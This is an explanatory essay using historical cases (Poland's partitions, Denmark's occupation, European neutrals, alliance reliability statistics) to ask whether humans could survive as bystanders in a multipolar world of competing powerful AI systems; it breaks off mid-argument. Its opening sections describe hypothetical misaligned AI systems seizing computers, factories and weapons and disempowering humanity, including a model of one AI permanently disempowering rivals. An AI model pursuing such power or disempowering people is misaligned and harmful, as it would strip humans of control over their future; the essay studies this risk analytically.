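# Do weaker bystanders survive wars between stronger rivals, and what this implies for multipolar AI

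## Bystanders, clients and patrons: the terms and the question

Suppose that several very capable AI systems compete for control of computers, factories and weapons, and that none of them can defeat all the others. Most have no interest in people, but a few want people to live and do well. Would those few be enough to keep people alive?

People in such a world would be bystanders. A bystander is a party with little power of its own in a conflict between stronger parties, whether or not it takes a side. Nobody has yet seen a war between AI systems, but many weak parties have been caught between strong ones, with very different outcomes. Switzerland was not invaded during the Second World War. Most of Denmark's Jews escaped deportation in 1943. Poland, which bordered Prussia, Austria and Russia, ceased to exist as a state in 1795. Most of the evidence on why these outcomes differed comes from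 historians and political scientists who were not considering AI.

People who expect a balance of power among AIs to bring safety often start from probabilities. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that one new AI in ten shares human values. If a single system beats all the others, people have a one-in-ten chance of a well-disposed ruler. If many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be on people's side, and people may gain some say as junior members of a coalition, as small states do. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* finds similar hope in history, because species and human groups with clashing goals have often ended up in arrangements short of catastrophe.

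Others doubt that having many AIs would help people. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human rules the world. Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, warns in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that AI companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems may go wrong together. *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that if one AI in ten were good, it might strike a deal on people's behalf, but argues that developers are nowhere near able to make one in ten good.

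### States, patrons and clients

A neutral is a state that declares it will take no part in a war and tries to keep its territory out of it, as Switzerland did in 1939. The *Convention (V) respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907) makes neutral territory inviolable and forbids the warring states to march troops or supply convoys across it. The neutral must refuse such crossings, intern any foreign troops it takes in, and apply any limits on arms exports equally to both sides. If it fights off an intruder, that does not count as a hostile act. But the convention applies only if every state in the war is a party to it, and it does not require anyone to defend a neutral.

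Neutrality is a policy, whereas a buffer state is defined by its location between two rival powers, as Poland lay between Prussia and Russia in the eighteenth century. Fazal (2004), in *State Death in the International System*, argues that this position is dangerous even when neither rival is especially greedy. Each fears that the other will take the buffer and grow stronger by it, so each has a reason to move first. All three states might benefit if both rivals promised to leave the buffer alone, but neither rival can make that promise believable.

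Political scientists say there is a commitment problem when a deal that would suit everyone fails because someone will later gain by breaking it and nobody can stop them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, used the idea to explain why wars happen. War is costly, so two rational rivals should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. They may still fight if one would have an incentive to break the bargain and no authority can enforce it. Denmark, for example, signed a non-aggression pact with Germany in 1939, at Germany's suggestion, and German troops invaded the following April because Denmark lay on the way to Norway.

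Some weak parties depend on a stronger one instead of standing aside. A patron is a strong party that protects or arms a weaker one, its client. In the early 1970s, Iran and the United States were patrons of Kurdish rebels in northern Iraq. Abandonment is a patron's failure to defend a client when the client needs it. The Kurds were abandoned in March 1975, when Iran came to terms with Iraq and the aid stopped.

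Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, used "abandonment" more narrowly, to mean breaking a specific alliance obligation. The Iraqi Kurds had no treaty for anyone to break, so the wider meaning fits clients better. Snyder's analysis of allies still helps explain why a patron might keep its promises vague. An ally that is sure of support may grow more aggressive and drag its protector into a war, which Snyder calls entrapment. The protector has more bargaining power over the ally if its commitment is weak and ambiguous, though a firm and explicit commitment would give it more leverage against the enemy. A patron that wants both to restrain its client and to deter the client's enemies therefore has to compromise, and the client may not learn how much support it can count on until it needs help.

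A settlement is a deal by which rivals end or avoid a war, regardless of who takes part in the negotiations. At Munich in September 1938, Britain, France, Germany and Italy agreed to give Germany the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking borderland of Czechoslovakia. No Czechoslovak took part in the talks. France had promised by treaty to help defend Czechoslovakia, so the settlement was also an abandonment, even in Snyder's narrow sense.

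### The terms for AI

In a multipolar AI world, several AI systems or groups of them hold great power and none dominates. For example, five systems built in different countries might each run their own data centres and robot factories, with none able to shut the others down. The alternative is a unipolar world, in which one system has beaten every rival or prevented any from emerging.

It is not obvious that a multipolar world would last long enough to matter. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model the question with three lengths of time. The attack time A is how long the leading system needs to plan and carry out an attack that permanently disempowers an undefended rival. The defence time D is how long the rival needs to prepare a defence, and the lag L is how far the rival trails the leader in development. The leader ends up alone if

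A < L + D.

The rival must be faster than the attacker to make up for its late start. In one worked example, the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack takes 6 and the defence 3, and a single winner is almost certain. With a lag of 15 and an attack time of 30, the chance of a single winner falls to about 0.3%. These figures only illustrate the model, and nobody has good estimates of the real values.

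A sympathetic AI faction is one or more powerful AI systems that want people to survive and do well, among others that do not care. The well-disposed tenth in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment is such a faction. The other systems may be misaligned, meaning that their aims differ from those their developers intended, without hating anyone. People who relied on a sympathetic faction would be its clients, which is the main reason to look at how human patrons have behaved.

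People with no AI ally might also try to protect themselves by playing one system off against another, as small nations between empires have tried to do. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) mentions this as a balance-of-power strategy and adds that a single system with an incentive to seize power could destabilise the arrangement.

### What it means to survive

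"Survive" can mean that the people live, or that the community keeps its self-rule, still choosing its own leaders and running its own courts and police. It can also mean that the state keeps its independence, above all its control over its dealings with other states. Political scientists call a state's formal loss of that control to another state "state death".

Denmark, which Germany occupied from 1940 to 1945, shows that a state can be officially neutral after losing its independence in practice. Germany invaded on 9 April 1940, and the Danish government surrendered within hours because it judged the German forces too strong to resist and feared the bombing of its towns. Aarhus University's *The occupation, 1940–1945* records that Germany still officially recognised Denmark as an independent neutral state. By November 1941, Denmark had joined Germany's anti-communist alliance, the Anti-Comintern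 Pact.

Denmark still kept much of its self-rule, however. The king, the parliament and the ministries stayed in place, and in March 1943, almost three years into the occupation, Danes voted in a parliamentary election. The parties of the national unity government won over 93% of the votes, and the Danish Nazi party never got above 2.1% during the occupation. Daily life went on much as before for most people, and Danes had one of the highest standards of living in wartime Europe, according to the National Museum of Denmark's *German occupation (1940-1945)*. In exchange, the government made some ugly concessions. It banned the Communist Party at Germany's request in 1941, and the police locked up many more communists than the Germans had asked for.

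Denmark then lost self-rule as well. After a wave of strikes in August 1943, Germany demanded the death penalty for sabotage. The Danish government refused, and it stopped functioning on 29 August. Local councils and civil servants kept working under German direction. Arrests and executions became more common, and about a hundred people died when German troops put down a strike in Copenhagen in the summer of 1944. Most Danes survived until the liberation in May 1945, although by then their country had been without independence for five years and without a government for nearly two.

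Danish Jews were in more danger than most Danes. German police came for them in October 1943, only weeks after the government fell. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, some 7,200 Jews reached Sweden by boat, almost 500 were sent to the Theresienstadt ghetto in occupied Czechoslovakia, and 51 of those deported died. The museum counts Denmark's largely independent government, which had passed no antisemitic measures, among the advantages that made the rescue possible. So a bystander can keep one kind of survival and lose another, but the three kinds are related. A community that still runs its own affairs is better able to keep its members alive, and the loss of self-rule may harm a minority within it most.

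The same ambiguity runs through the argument about AI. Carlsmith uses chimpanzees to warn about disempowerment, which can happen to a species without it going extinct. *What if there are lots of different AIs?* defines success as people surviving permanently and being happy, healthy and free. The claim that a friendly AI would prevent extinction is weaker than the claim that it would prevent disempowerment or achieve that kind of success, and it could be true even if people lost all control over their future.

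### How bystanders come to harm

Bystanders come to harm in four main ways. They may be in the path of the fighting, like the Danes in 1940, whose country Germany wanted mainly as a step towards Norway. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, who on balance prefer a world of many AIs, concede that people could likewise become a "civilian casualty" of a long war between AIs. A stronger party may treat bystanders as friends of its enemy and attack them, as the Ottoman government did to its Armenian subjects in 1915, when it was at war with Russia. A patron may abandon them. Or rivals may trade them away in a settlement, as happened to Czechoslovakia, and this can happen even to a bystander that never had a patron.

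The routes often overlap. Iran dropped the Iraqi Kurds as part of a settlement with Iraq, so they were both abandoned and traded. Distinguishing the routes is still useful because what helps against one may not help against another. Mountains and a well-trained army can lead an invader to go around a people's territory, but they help less when a protector has just signed that territory away. Having a protector can also lead the protector's rivals to see a people as their enemy's friend.

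Each historical case isolates one of these routes or a way of escaping it. The European neutrals of the two world wars include countries that lay in an army's path and others that an army could have taken but did not. Native American nations between the European empires played the rivals against each other and then had to live with the treaties those rivals made. The Kurds and the harkis (Algerians who fought on the French side in Algeria's war of independence) show what happens to armed clients when the patron leaves. The Armenians had protectors abroad, while the Danish Jews had protectors at home and could reach a neutral country by boat. Animals in human wars are the extreme case because they have no power and no say in any settlement, though some have had human friends.

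Cases picked in this way cannot give a survival rate. If five of the eight bystanders survived, that proportion would mostly reflect who chose the cases. Historians tend to write more about famous rescues and betrayals than about weak countries that sat unharmed between two rivals for a century. Calculating a rate requires a full list that includes these uneventful cases. Fazal did this kind of study for states, using event history analysis, which follows each state over time to identify the features associated with its disappearance. Fazal found that buffer states were significantly more likely to die than others. According to the publisher's summary of Fazal's later book, *State Death*, there are rare exceptions where something limits the neighbours' resources or incentives to conquer. Chosen cases are better suited to showing what such limits look like and how they hold or fail.

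No comparable list exists for minorities, client militias or animals. Even for states, a list of conquests and occupations omits much of what matters to their inhabitants. Denmark would appear once, as occupied in April 1940, and the entry would not show that the country held an election in 1943 or that most of its Jews escaped by boat to Sweden that year.

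## How often states between rivals disappear and allies break promises

Fazal provides a fuller list for states, starting in 1816, just after the Napoleonic Wars. Nearly half of the countries that existed then have since disappeared. For example, Prussia defeated and annexed Hanover in 1866, while Bavaria signed a treaty in 1870 to join the new German Empire and kept its own king.

State death, the loss of control over foreign policy to another state, is sometimes reversed. The United States occupied the Dominican Republic in 1916 and ran it through a military government until 1924, so by this definition the Dominican Republic died and later returned. Fazal classifies both conquest and occupation as violent state death, a category that includes Hanover and the Dominican Republic but not Bavaria.

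It takes more judgement to say which states are buffers, because that depends on which countries count as rivals and how much territory counts as lying between them. Eighteenth-century Poland is easy to classify, but the Cold War is harder because the United States and the Soviet Union had an ocean and most of Europe between them, and a loose rule would make half a continent buffers. A country can also stop being a buffer without changing internally. Luxembourg still lies between France and Germany, as it did in 1914, but they are no longer rivals.

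Event history analysis handles such changes by recording, for each state in each year, whether it was a buffer, how strong it was, whether it had allies and whether it died. It then estimates the hazard, which is the chance that a state alive at the start of a year will die during that year. The estimate also includes states that last until the end of the study, since each year they survived is evidence about the hazard.

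Small differences in a state's yearly risk of disappearing become large over time. If about half of a group of states disappear over the 129 years from 1816 to 1945, the average risk is about 0.5% a year. A state facing that risk has a 22% chance of disappearing within fifty years. At twice the yearly risk, the chance is 39%.

Fazal found that buffers were still at higher risk after controlling for each state's power and alliances and for changes after the Second World War. A state's power was only tenuously related to its survival, which fits poorly with the common view that states survive by building up their strength. One possible reason is that a stronger buffer is harder to conquer but also more valuable, so each rival has more to fear from the other taking it.

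### A race that neither rival wants

A game with invented numbers shows how fear alone can destroy a buffer state. Rivals A and B each decide whether to leave the country between them alone or move in. In each cell, the first number is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B leaves it alone | B moves in |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves it alone** | 3, 3 | −6, 2 |
| **A moves in** | 2, −6 | 1, 1 |

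Each rival would rather leave the buffer alone (3) than own all of it (2), since conquest takes resources and a frontier free of enemy troops is useful. If both move in, they divide the country and get 1 each. The worst outcome for either is to hold back while the other takes everything, because that puts the enemy's army on its border.

Let q be the chance, in A's estimation, that B will move in. Leaving the buffer alone is worth 3(1 − q) − 6q, or 3 − 9q, to A. Moving in is worth 2(1 − q) + q, or 2 − q. So A does better by holding back only if

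q < 1/8.

Two governments that both want the buffer to survive will therefore destroy it if each sees more than a 12.5% chance that the other will do so first. B can also do this calculation from A's position, and knowing that A is worried gives B more reason to worry that A will act first.

With the payoffs above, B would mean it if it promised to stay out. But a greedier B, for whom taking the whole buffer is worth 4 instead of 2, would make the same promise and then move in, because it does better by moving in whatever A does. If A thinks there is a one-in-seven chance that B is the greedy kind, the promise is not enough to hold A back. If both rivals are greedy, both move in and get 1 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had stayed out.

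If every invader loses an extra c, A holds back as long as q < (1 + c)/8, so an extra loss of 3 would keep A out even if the chance that B is coming were just under one half. The buffer's own army, mountains, or a distant power that punishes conquerors might impose that loss. Fazal's weak result for power may mean that few buffers could impose a large enough loss by themselves.

### The partitions of Poland

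Real rivals can also negotiate and may agree to split the buffer state between them. Russia and Prussia partitioned Poland three times, twice with Austria.

By the early 1770s Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire, and its likely gains alarmed Austria enough that the two might have fought. Frederick II of Prussia pushed for all three powers to take land from Poland instead, with none gaining too much on the others. They signed the treaties in August 1772, and Poland lost almost a third of its territory. Its parliament ratified the loss the next year with foreign troops in the capital.

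The Poles then did much of what a threatened state is supposed to do, making a defensive alliance with Prussia in 1790 and adopting a constitution in May 1791 meant to strengthen the government. Russia invaded in 1792. Prussia refused to help, arguing that the new constitution had changed the country it had promised to defend, and in January 1793 it joined Russia in a second partition. After a Polish uprising failed in 1794, Russia, Prussia and Austria took what was left in 1795. Poland did not regain independence until 1918.

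The three powers never went to war with each other over Poland in those 23 years. In the game above, if A sees a one-in-four chance that B will move in, leaving the buffer alone is worth 0.75 to A on average, while an agreed division is worth 1 for certain. A division is also easier to enforce than a promise to stay out, because each power keeps troops in its own share and does not need to trust the others. So the rivals solved their commitment problem with each other by dividing Poland until no Polish state was left.

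Fear was only part of the reason for Poland's partition, though. Prussia had long wanted the strip of Polish land that separated Brandenburg from East Prussia, and would have wanted it even if its neighbours had been harmless. Russia already dominated all of Poland informally, and arguably had the least to gain from dividing it. The partitions also took place before 1816, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not included in the statistics.

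### Position or land?

Buffer states may also die because their neighbours want their land, as Prussia did. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen (2012), in *When States Die*, found that involvement in a territorial dispute reliably predicts state death. They offered this as an addition to Fazal's account, since disputes over land raise the stakes of a conflict. But a territorial dispute may also be what makes a country a buffer. If two powers become rivals because they both want the country between them, that country is a buffer by definition, and sooner or later one of them takes it. Buffers would then die more often than other states, but only because somebody already wanted their land.

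The political scientist Douglas Lemke tested this stronger version on a much larger set of cases. *How States Die* (Lemke 2025) counts any state-like body that controls a populated territory as a state, whether or not other governments recognise it. The data, which go back to 1810, therefore include "territorial contenders" such as Somaliland, which has governed itself since breaking away from Somalia in 1991, and rebels strong enough to keep a government out of part of its own country.

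The book's chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025) reports strong evidence for the buffer effect in this larger population. It finds no evidence that territorial disagreements explain both why some states are buffers and why they die. Buffers were more likely to lose their wars, which accounts for part of their higher death rate.

This is good evidence that position matters, because the effect appeared again among many actors missing from earlier counts. It is weaker evidence against the importance of land, because territorial disagreements are hard to measure for a rebel group with no official borders, and a poor measure can hide a real effect. Valeriano and Van Benthuysen's result may still hold for recognised states.

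Lemke also defines state death differently. Somalia counts as a death in 1991, when its government collapsed, although no foreign power took control of its foreign policy. In a review of the book, the political scientist Gleditsch calls the definition unconventional because it includes cases in which a territorial contender replaces a government. By that rule, China would count as a state death in 1949, when the Communists won, although no outside power conquered it. Lemke's deaths therefore include conquest, collapse and civil war, and buffers may do badly for different reasons in each. For example, a rival that would never invade a buffer might still arm one side in its civil war.

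The two scholars agree about strength despite their different definitions. Lemke finds that a state's strength is unrelated to its death, and that states that win their conflicts do not last longer. According to Gleditsch's review, defeat does raise the risk of death. A weak state in a dangerous place therefore seems unable to secure lasting safety by winning a war, though losing one can destroy it.

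### Conquest after 1945

The biggest change in the record came after the Second World War, when violent state death almost stopped. Among the exceptions, North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam in 1975, and Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990, though a US-led coalition drove the Iraqis out within seven months.

Fazal credits a norm against conquest, backed by American power. In the game's terms, the United States added to the penalty for moving in, so buffers no longer had to impose all of it themselves. Kuwait is the clearest example. But much else changed after 1945, including the spread of nuclear weapons and the division of Europe into two armed blocs, and timing alone cannot show which change was responsible. Gleditsch notes that Lemke's results fit a rule-based society of states better than they fit realism, the view that power decides outcomes. Oddly, the period's norm of sovereignty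 appears to have lowered death rates more for unrecognised contenders than for sovereign states.

If the norm depends on American power and preferences, it can weaken when they change. Fazal said as much in an interview, E-International Relations' *Tanisha Fazal* (2014), soon after Russia took Crimea. Fazal was not surprised that Russia was "nibbling" at Ukraine, which was in some ways a buffer between Russia and NATO. Russia sent soldiers without insignia and talked about self-determination, which suggested that it still saw some value in appearing to obey the law. Fazal thought such marginal violations were very risky for the norm, and guessed that the West would have responded much more strongly if Russia had tried to take the whole country.

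Russia made that attempt in February 2022. Western governments responded more strongly, with weapons and heavy sanctions, but did not send their armies to fight. Ukraine kept its government and its control over foreign policy, but it endured a long war and lost a large part of its territory. Under a norm that keeps states from disappearing, people may still be in great danger.

### How often allies keep their word

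Poland's alliance with Prussia failed within three years. How typical that is depends on which years and promises are counted. Estimates of how often allies honour their commitments in war range from about 14% to about 75%.

Early studies measured how often states joined their allies' wars and found that they did so about a quarter of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) examined what the treaties required. Many apply only to a particular enemy or region, and many do not require anyone to fight, so a state can stay out of an ally's war without breaking a promise. After taking these terms into account, the paper found that allies had honoured 74.5% of their commitments.

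Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) used the same approach but extended it from 1945 to 2003. Their overall figure fell to 50%, according to Storm (2023) in *Measuring alliance reliability*, a critical review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. For defence pacts, which promise military help against an attack, it was 41%. The most recent estimate, from Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, is higher, at about two-thirds over two centuries. They used updated data and several ways of counting.

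| Study | Period | Promises | Honoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816 to 1944 | Several types | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816 to 2003 | Several types | 50% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816 to 2003 | Defence pacts | 41% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1945 to 2003 | Defence pacts | 14% |
| Chiba and colleagues | About 200 years | Several types | About 67% |

Most of the gap between the first two studies comes from the years after 1945. Storm counts 59 tests of defence pacts before 1945 and 43 afterwards. Those counts and the percentages imply that allies honoured about 36 of the earlier 59, or 61%, and only six of the later 43.

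Some of this collapse comes from how researchers count. Under Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's rule, an ally has joined a war only if it contributes at least 1,000 troops or loses at least 100 people in battle. In August 1958, China began shelling islands held by Taiwan a few kilometres off the Chinese coast. The United States supplied air-to-air missiles that helped Taiwan's pilots win their battles, landed howitzers that could fire nuclear shells, and escorted supply convoys. China declared a ceasefire on 6 October and Taiwan kept the islands, but the dataset records a broken American promise. It also records a broken promise for Hungary, which fared far worse in 1956 when its own ally, the Soviet Union, sent an army to crush its government.

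The coding can also make alliances look more protective than they were, because it counts a promise as honoured if the ally fights, even if the state it promised to defend is lost. Britain and France had promised to defend Poland, and when Germany invaded in 1939 they declared war and fought, so their promise counts as honoured. Germany and the Soviet Union still divided Poland within about five weeks, as they had secretly agreed to do.

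Chiba and colleagues attribute the low reliability of multilateral alliances after 1945 to a small number of closely related cases. In the list that Storm reproduces, the Arab League's defence treaty appears seven times, always as violated. But removing all seven would raise the rate at which defence pacts were honoured after 1945 only from 14% to about 17%, so repeated cases cannot be the main reason for Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's low figure.

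The risk of a broken promise also varies by state, which the averages don't show. Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), which covers commitments made between 1816 and 1944, found that states were more likely to break a commitment if their power or their way of making policy had changed since they signed it. Major powers and non-democracies were also more likely to break commitments, which Leeds attributed to doing so harming them less. IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* disputes the finding on democracies and attributes reliability to the strategic situation and the opportunities to back out. The finding on major powers is more worrying for weak states, because major powers are the allies they most need.

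### Which promises get tested

All these studies look only at alliances that ended up in a war. States are less likely to attack a country if they expect its allies to fight, so the most credible promises may never be tested. Storm calculates that wars tested 53% of the defence alliances active before 1945 but only 19% of those active afterwards. NATO is missing from the later tests. Its members invoked the treaty after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but the dataset covers only wars between states.

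Johnson and Wolford (2023), in *Alliance Reliability and Dispute Escalation*, looked for this effect in disputes between 1816 and 2000. They used large changes in allies' military strength as a sign of unreliability, because enemies can see such changes in advance and they often precede broken promises. States whose allies had undergone these changes were more likely to face a challenge.

An invented example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose there are 80 firm alliances, whose members would keep their promises 95% of the time, and 20 shaky ones, whose members would do so 25% of the time. The overall rate is 81%. If enemies attack four of the firm alliances and ten of the shaky ones, allies will keep an average of 6.3 of those 14 promises, and a researcher who looks only at wars will report a rate of about 45%.

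A weak state choosing an ally in peacetime should look at the 81% figure, but once an enemy has attacked, the 45% figure is the better guide, because the attack suggests that the enemy expects the ally not to fight. Written promises may therefore help mostly by deterring attacks.

Studies that begin with wars can also be biased in the other direction, because they miss some broken promises. Johnson and Wolford also found that disputes involving doubtful alliances were less likely to escalate. They explain this by suggesting that the threatened state doubts its ally too and makes concessions instead of fighting alone, which leaves no war and no broken promise to count. Czechoslovakia gave up the Sudetenland in 1938 without a fight after France deserted it, so these studies would miss one of the best-known abandonments. They would also miss clients without treaties, such as the Iraqi Kurds.

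## European neutrals in the two world wars

Sixteen European countries were neutral when the Second World War began in September 1939, according to *The Economics of Neutrality* (Golson, 2011). Only Ireland, Portugal, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey were still neutral in June 1941. Of the other ten, six had been occupied by Germany and its allies, and four had joined Germany's side.

All sixteen countries were neutral at the start of the war, so neutrality alone cannot explain which ones survived. It is more useful to compare a neutral country's experience with its own in an earlier war, or with that of a neighbour that Germany treated differently.

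### The invader's calculation

Golson models neutrality as a bargain in which the invader compares what it would gain by conquest with what it already gets from leaving the neutral alone. The comparison has four parts. V is the value of the territory, including its ports, its mines and the route it offers to somewhere else. R is the value of keeping the territory out of a rival's hands. C is the cost of conquest, including any new enemies it brings. T is the trade and services that the invader would lose. Invasion pays if

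V + R > C + T.

Suppose V is 30, R is 10, C is 25 and T is 20. The invader would gain 40 from conquest and lose 45, so it stays out. Then it learns that its rival may land troops in the neutral country next month, and R rises from 10 to 25. The invader would now gain 55 and still lose 45, although the neutral has done nothing differently.

The neutral has to add more than 10 to C or T to be safe again. It can raise C with a better army or by preparing to blow up its own bridges and mines, and it can raise T by selling more or charging less. It has little influence over V and R, which depend on geography and on the invader's other war. Golson adds that the neutral will not give away more than it would lose in an invasion.

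### Belgium in 1870 and 1914

France and Prussia fought next to Belgium in 1870, and both left it alone. In 1914 Germany marched through Belgium to attack France. In both years Belgium was a buffer between the same two rivals, and an 1839 treaty guaranteed its neutrality. *Innocent Blood*, a student paper by Bollt, compares the two decisions and is a useful guide to the scholarship on small neutrals.

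In 1870, Britain told France and Prussia that if either broke the treaty, it would support the other. Moltke the Elder, the Prussian chief of staff, accepted that he could not use neutral territory and planned his campaign for the space between Luxembourg and Basel. That was enough room to encircle the French, so a route through Belgium would have added little. Napoleon III might have gained more from going through Belgium, but in Bollt's account he had no real campaign plan.

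By 1914 the route through Belgium was much more valuable to Germany. France had fortified its German border and allied with Russia, and Germany's army was about six times as large as in 1870 and needed space to deploy. Alfred von Schlieffen, an earlier chief of staff, had proposed to defeat France in six weeks and then turn east before the slow-moving Russians were ready. His timetable left no time to besiege the French forts. Belgium's army had grown only from about 83,000 mobilised men to 117,000 since 1870.

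The possibility of British intervention should still have discouraged an invasion of Belgium. The French commander, Joffre, also wanted to attack through Belgium, but President Poincaré forbade it because France might lose British support. Moltke the Younger, who had succeeded Schlieffen as German chief of staff, expected to defeat any British troops along with the French. Germany's civilian leaders knew of the plan and did not demand changes. Britain declared war on the day German troops entered Belgium and fought until Germany's defeat four years later.

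Bollt concludes that the judgement of leaders in strong states affects what happens to weak ones. The comparison partly supports this, because French and German leaders faced the same British threat and only the French took it seriously. But Belgium's position had worsened so much since 1870 that even a careful German government would have been tempted to invade.

### The Netherlands in 1914 and 1940

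Schlieffen had planned to cross the Netherlands as well as Belgium, because Belgian forts at Liège and Namur controlled the roads and railways of the Meuse valley, as the University of Liège explains. Moltke the Younger dropped the Dutch route and accepted that his troops would have to storm Liège at the start of the war.

Bollt, drawing on the historian Maartje Abbenhuis, credits the Dutch army of 200,000 men with deterring a German invasion. The army only had to make a detour through the Netherlands do Germany more harm than good, which did not require being able to defeat Germany. Trade also gave Germany a reason to stay out. Moltke expected a British blockade and wanted the Netherlands to be the "windpipe" through which Germany could still import goods, but Britain would have closed the Dutch ports if Germany had seized them. So C and T were both high, while V was only the convenience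 of a wider invasion route.

According to Klinkert's *Military and Strategy (The Netherlands)* (2017), the Dutch mobilised within three days in August 1914, and the German army took great care not to cross the border in Limburg, the strip of Dutch land closest to its route.

By 1940, aircraft had given Germany more reason to invade the Netherlands. In October 1939, Hitler ordered an offensive in the west to take Dutch, Belgian and French territory as a base for air and sea war against Britain, and as a shield for the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region. Klinkert notes that Jan Smuts, a member of the British War Cabinet, had already pointed out regularly in 1918 that British bombers could reach the Ruhr from the Netherlands. Germany also had less need of a neutral Netherlands as a route for imports, since it could now import raw materials through the Soviet Union.

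When Germany invaded on 10 May 1940, the Dutch had 400,000 men under arms, twice as many as in 1914, but Golson's figures show no tanks, no modern aircraft and only obsolete heavy guns. Germany bombed Rotterdam four days later, and the Dutch army surrendered the next day. Dutch policy had hardly changed between the wars, so the quality of Dutch diplomacy can't easily explain why the Netherlands stayed out of the first war but was invaded in the second.

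### Norway, Denmark and Sweden in April 1940

Germany imported much of its iron ore from northern Sweden, and a large part of it went through the Norwegian port of Narvik in winter. Britain and France wanted to stop these shipments, and Britain began mining Norwegian waters on 8 April 1940. Germany invaded Norway the next day because, in Golson's account, it feared that the British would get there first. R had jumped before the invasion, as it does in the worked example.

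The German navy wanted bases in Norway, which made the country highly valuable to occupy. Norway had only 56,000 men to defend a very long coast. Denmark had 14,000 and lay between Germany and Norway. Wylie notes in *Victims or actors?* that the airfield at Aalborg, in northern Denmark, was enough to justify occupying the country.

Golson observes that Norway and Denmark had offered Germany only limited concessions. But more trade probably would not have saved them, because it would not have removed Germany's fear of what Britain would do.

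Germany did not invade Sweden, even though the iron mines were there. It was already getting the ore, and an invasion might have interrupted the supply. Sweden could also mobilize about 400,000 men. The German conquest of Norway and Denmark made Sweden safer in one respect, because Britain could then hardly reach it and Germany had little to gain by occupying it to keep the British out. Most of the ore now went through the Baltic port of Luleå.

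### What the surviving neutrals supplied

Sweden supplied between 23% and 28% of Germany's iron ore in each year from 1941 to 1944. A German study from the mid-1930s estimated that a ton of pig iron cost about 46 Reichsmarks to make from Swedish ore, including tax, and 97 from German ore. Sweden did not raise its price during the war to match the ore's value to Germany, but it did hold back on quantity. Golson cites an estimate that Sweden could have sent the German bloc 73% more ore than it did.

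Ball-bearings may have mattered more, because aircraft engines, tanks and guns all need them. The Swedish company SKF and its German subsidiary supplied 59% of Germany's ball-bearings by value in 1942. Most of these came from the subsidiary's factories in Germany, which relied on Swedish machines and designs. But direct exports from Sweden grew from about 8 million kronor in 1939 to 46 million in 1943, which broke a promise to Britain to keep exports to Germany at or below their 1938 level.

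Sweden meanwhile let British boats and aircraft smuggle ball-bearings out through the German blockade, and received American petrol in return. Golson points out in a VoxEU column that bearings made from British materials failed so much more often that the Royal Air Force had to ground many planes. Neither side could easily have replaced what it got from Sweden.

Switzerland sold machinery, metal goods and watches, along with banking and insurance. It also acted as a protecting power for both sides, looking after each side's prisoners, citizens and property in enemy countries. Spain did similar work for Germany, earning £387,000 from it in 1941 and £5.6 million in 1944.

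Spain and Portugal had wolfram, the ore of tungsten, which hardens steel for machine tools and armour-piercing shells. Both sides wanted it, and the Allies bought large amounts mainly to keep it from Germany. Spain benefited greatly, and its goods trade with the United States went from a deficit of £5.2 million in 1941 to a surplus of £3 million in 1944.

The neutrals gave some of their help on credit. In 1945 Germany owed Switzerland the equivalent of 10.7% of Swiss GDP, and by the end of the war Britain owed Portugal the equivalent of 28.6% of Portuguese GDP. These loans resemble insurance premiums, because a government fighting for survival may never repay such large debts.

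Neutrals also promised more than they delivered. Spain offered Germany 100,000 workers, but the number there never reached 10,000. Switzerland promised thousands and allowed 1,800 to go. Golson thinks the promises themselves helped discourage an invasion, because Germany had some reason to wait for workers who might still come.

In most of these relationships, however, the warring states paid more for neutral services than they earned from the neutrals, and they often had to pay in gold, so not all of this was tribute. A neutral with something scarce to sell could be both safer and richer.

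### Who bore the moral cost

The neutrals often protected themselves in ways that harmed other people. Under an agreement of July 1940, Swedish railways carried German soldiers to and from occupied Norway. In June 1941 the Swedish government let a German division cross the country to Finland to fight the Soviet Union. The law of neutrality plainly forbade such troop transit, and the rail traffic to Norway made the occupation easier to maintain. Sweden ended the troop traffic in August 1943, when Germany was losing, and took in Denmark's Jews two months later.

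The gold that Germany used to pay its neutral suppliers came partly from the central banks of conquered countries and partly from murdered Jews. Switzerland, which stayed out of the war, bought gold that Germany had taken from the reserves of Belgium and the Netherlands, which had also been neutral until Germany invaded them.

Switzerland also tightened its rules against refugees. It even asked Germany to mark Jews' passports with a "J", according to *Swiss Neutrality Examined* (Dreyer and Jesse, 2014), which draws on the official Swiss inquiry of the 1990s. The inquiry found that Switzerland had, to some extent, compromised its national morality for its national interest.

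Golson leaves these moral questions aside on the grounds that nobody can measure them, and asks whether Sweden should have ended trade and let its people starve and freeze. That is a fair question about coal and food, but a weaker defence of the passport stamp, which gave Germany nothing it needed for the war.

### Why two powers are harder to appease than one

Helping one side in a war usually hurts the other, so a neutral between two strong powers can make one more hostile by satisfying the other. Golson includes this in a second version of the model, where each warring state also considers how much its enemy gains from the neutral.

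The earlier inequality shows how much difference this can make. Suppose the neutral gives each power the same amount of trade, T, and that each unit given to one power harms the other by k units. Invading would now bring each power an extra benefit of kT, because it would cut off the enemy's supplies. Each stays out only if V + R + kT is less than C + T, which means that

T > (V + R − C) / (1 − k).

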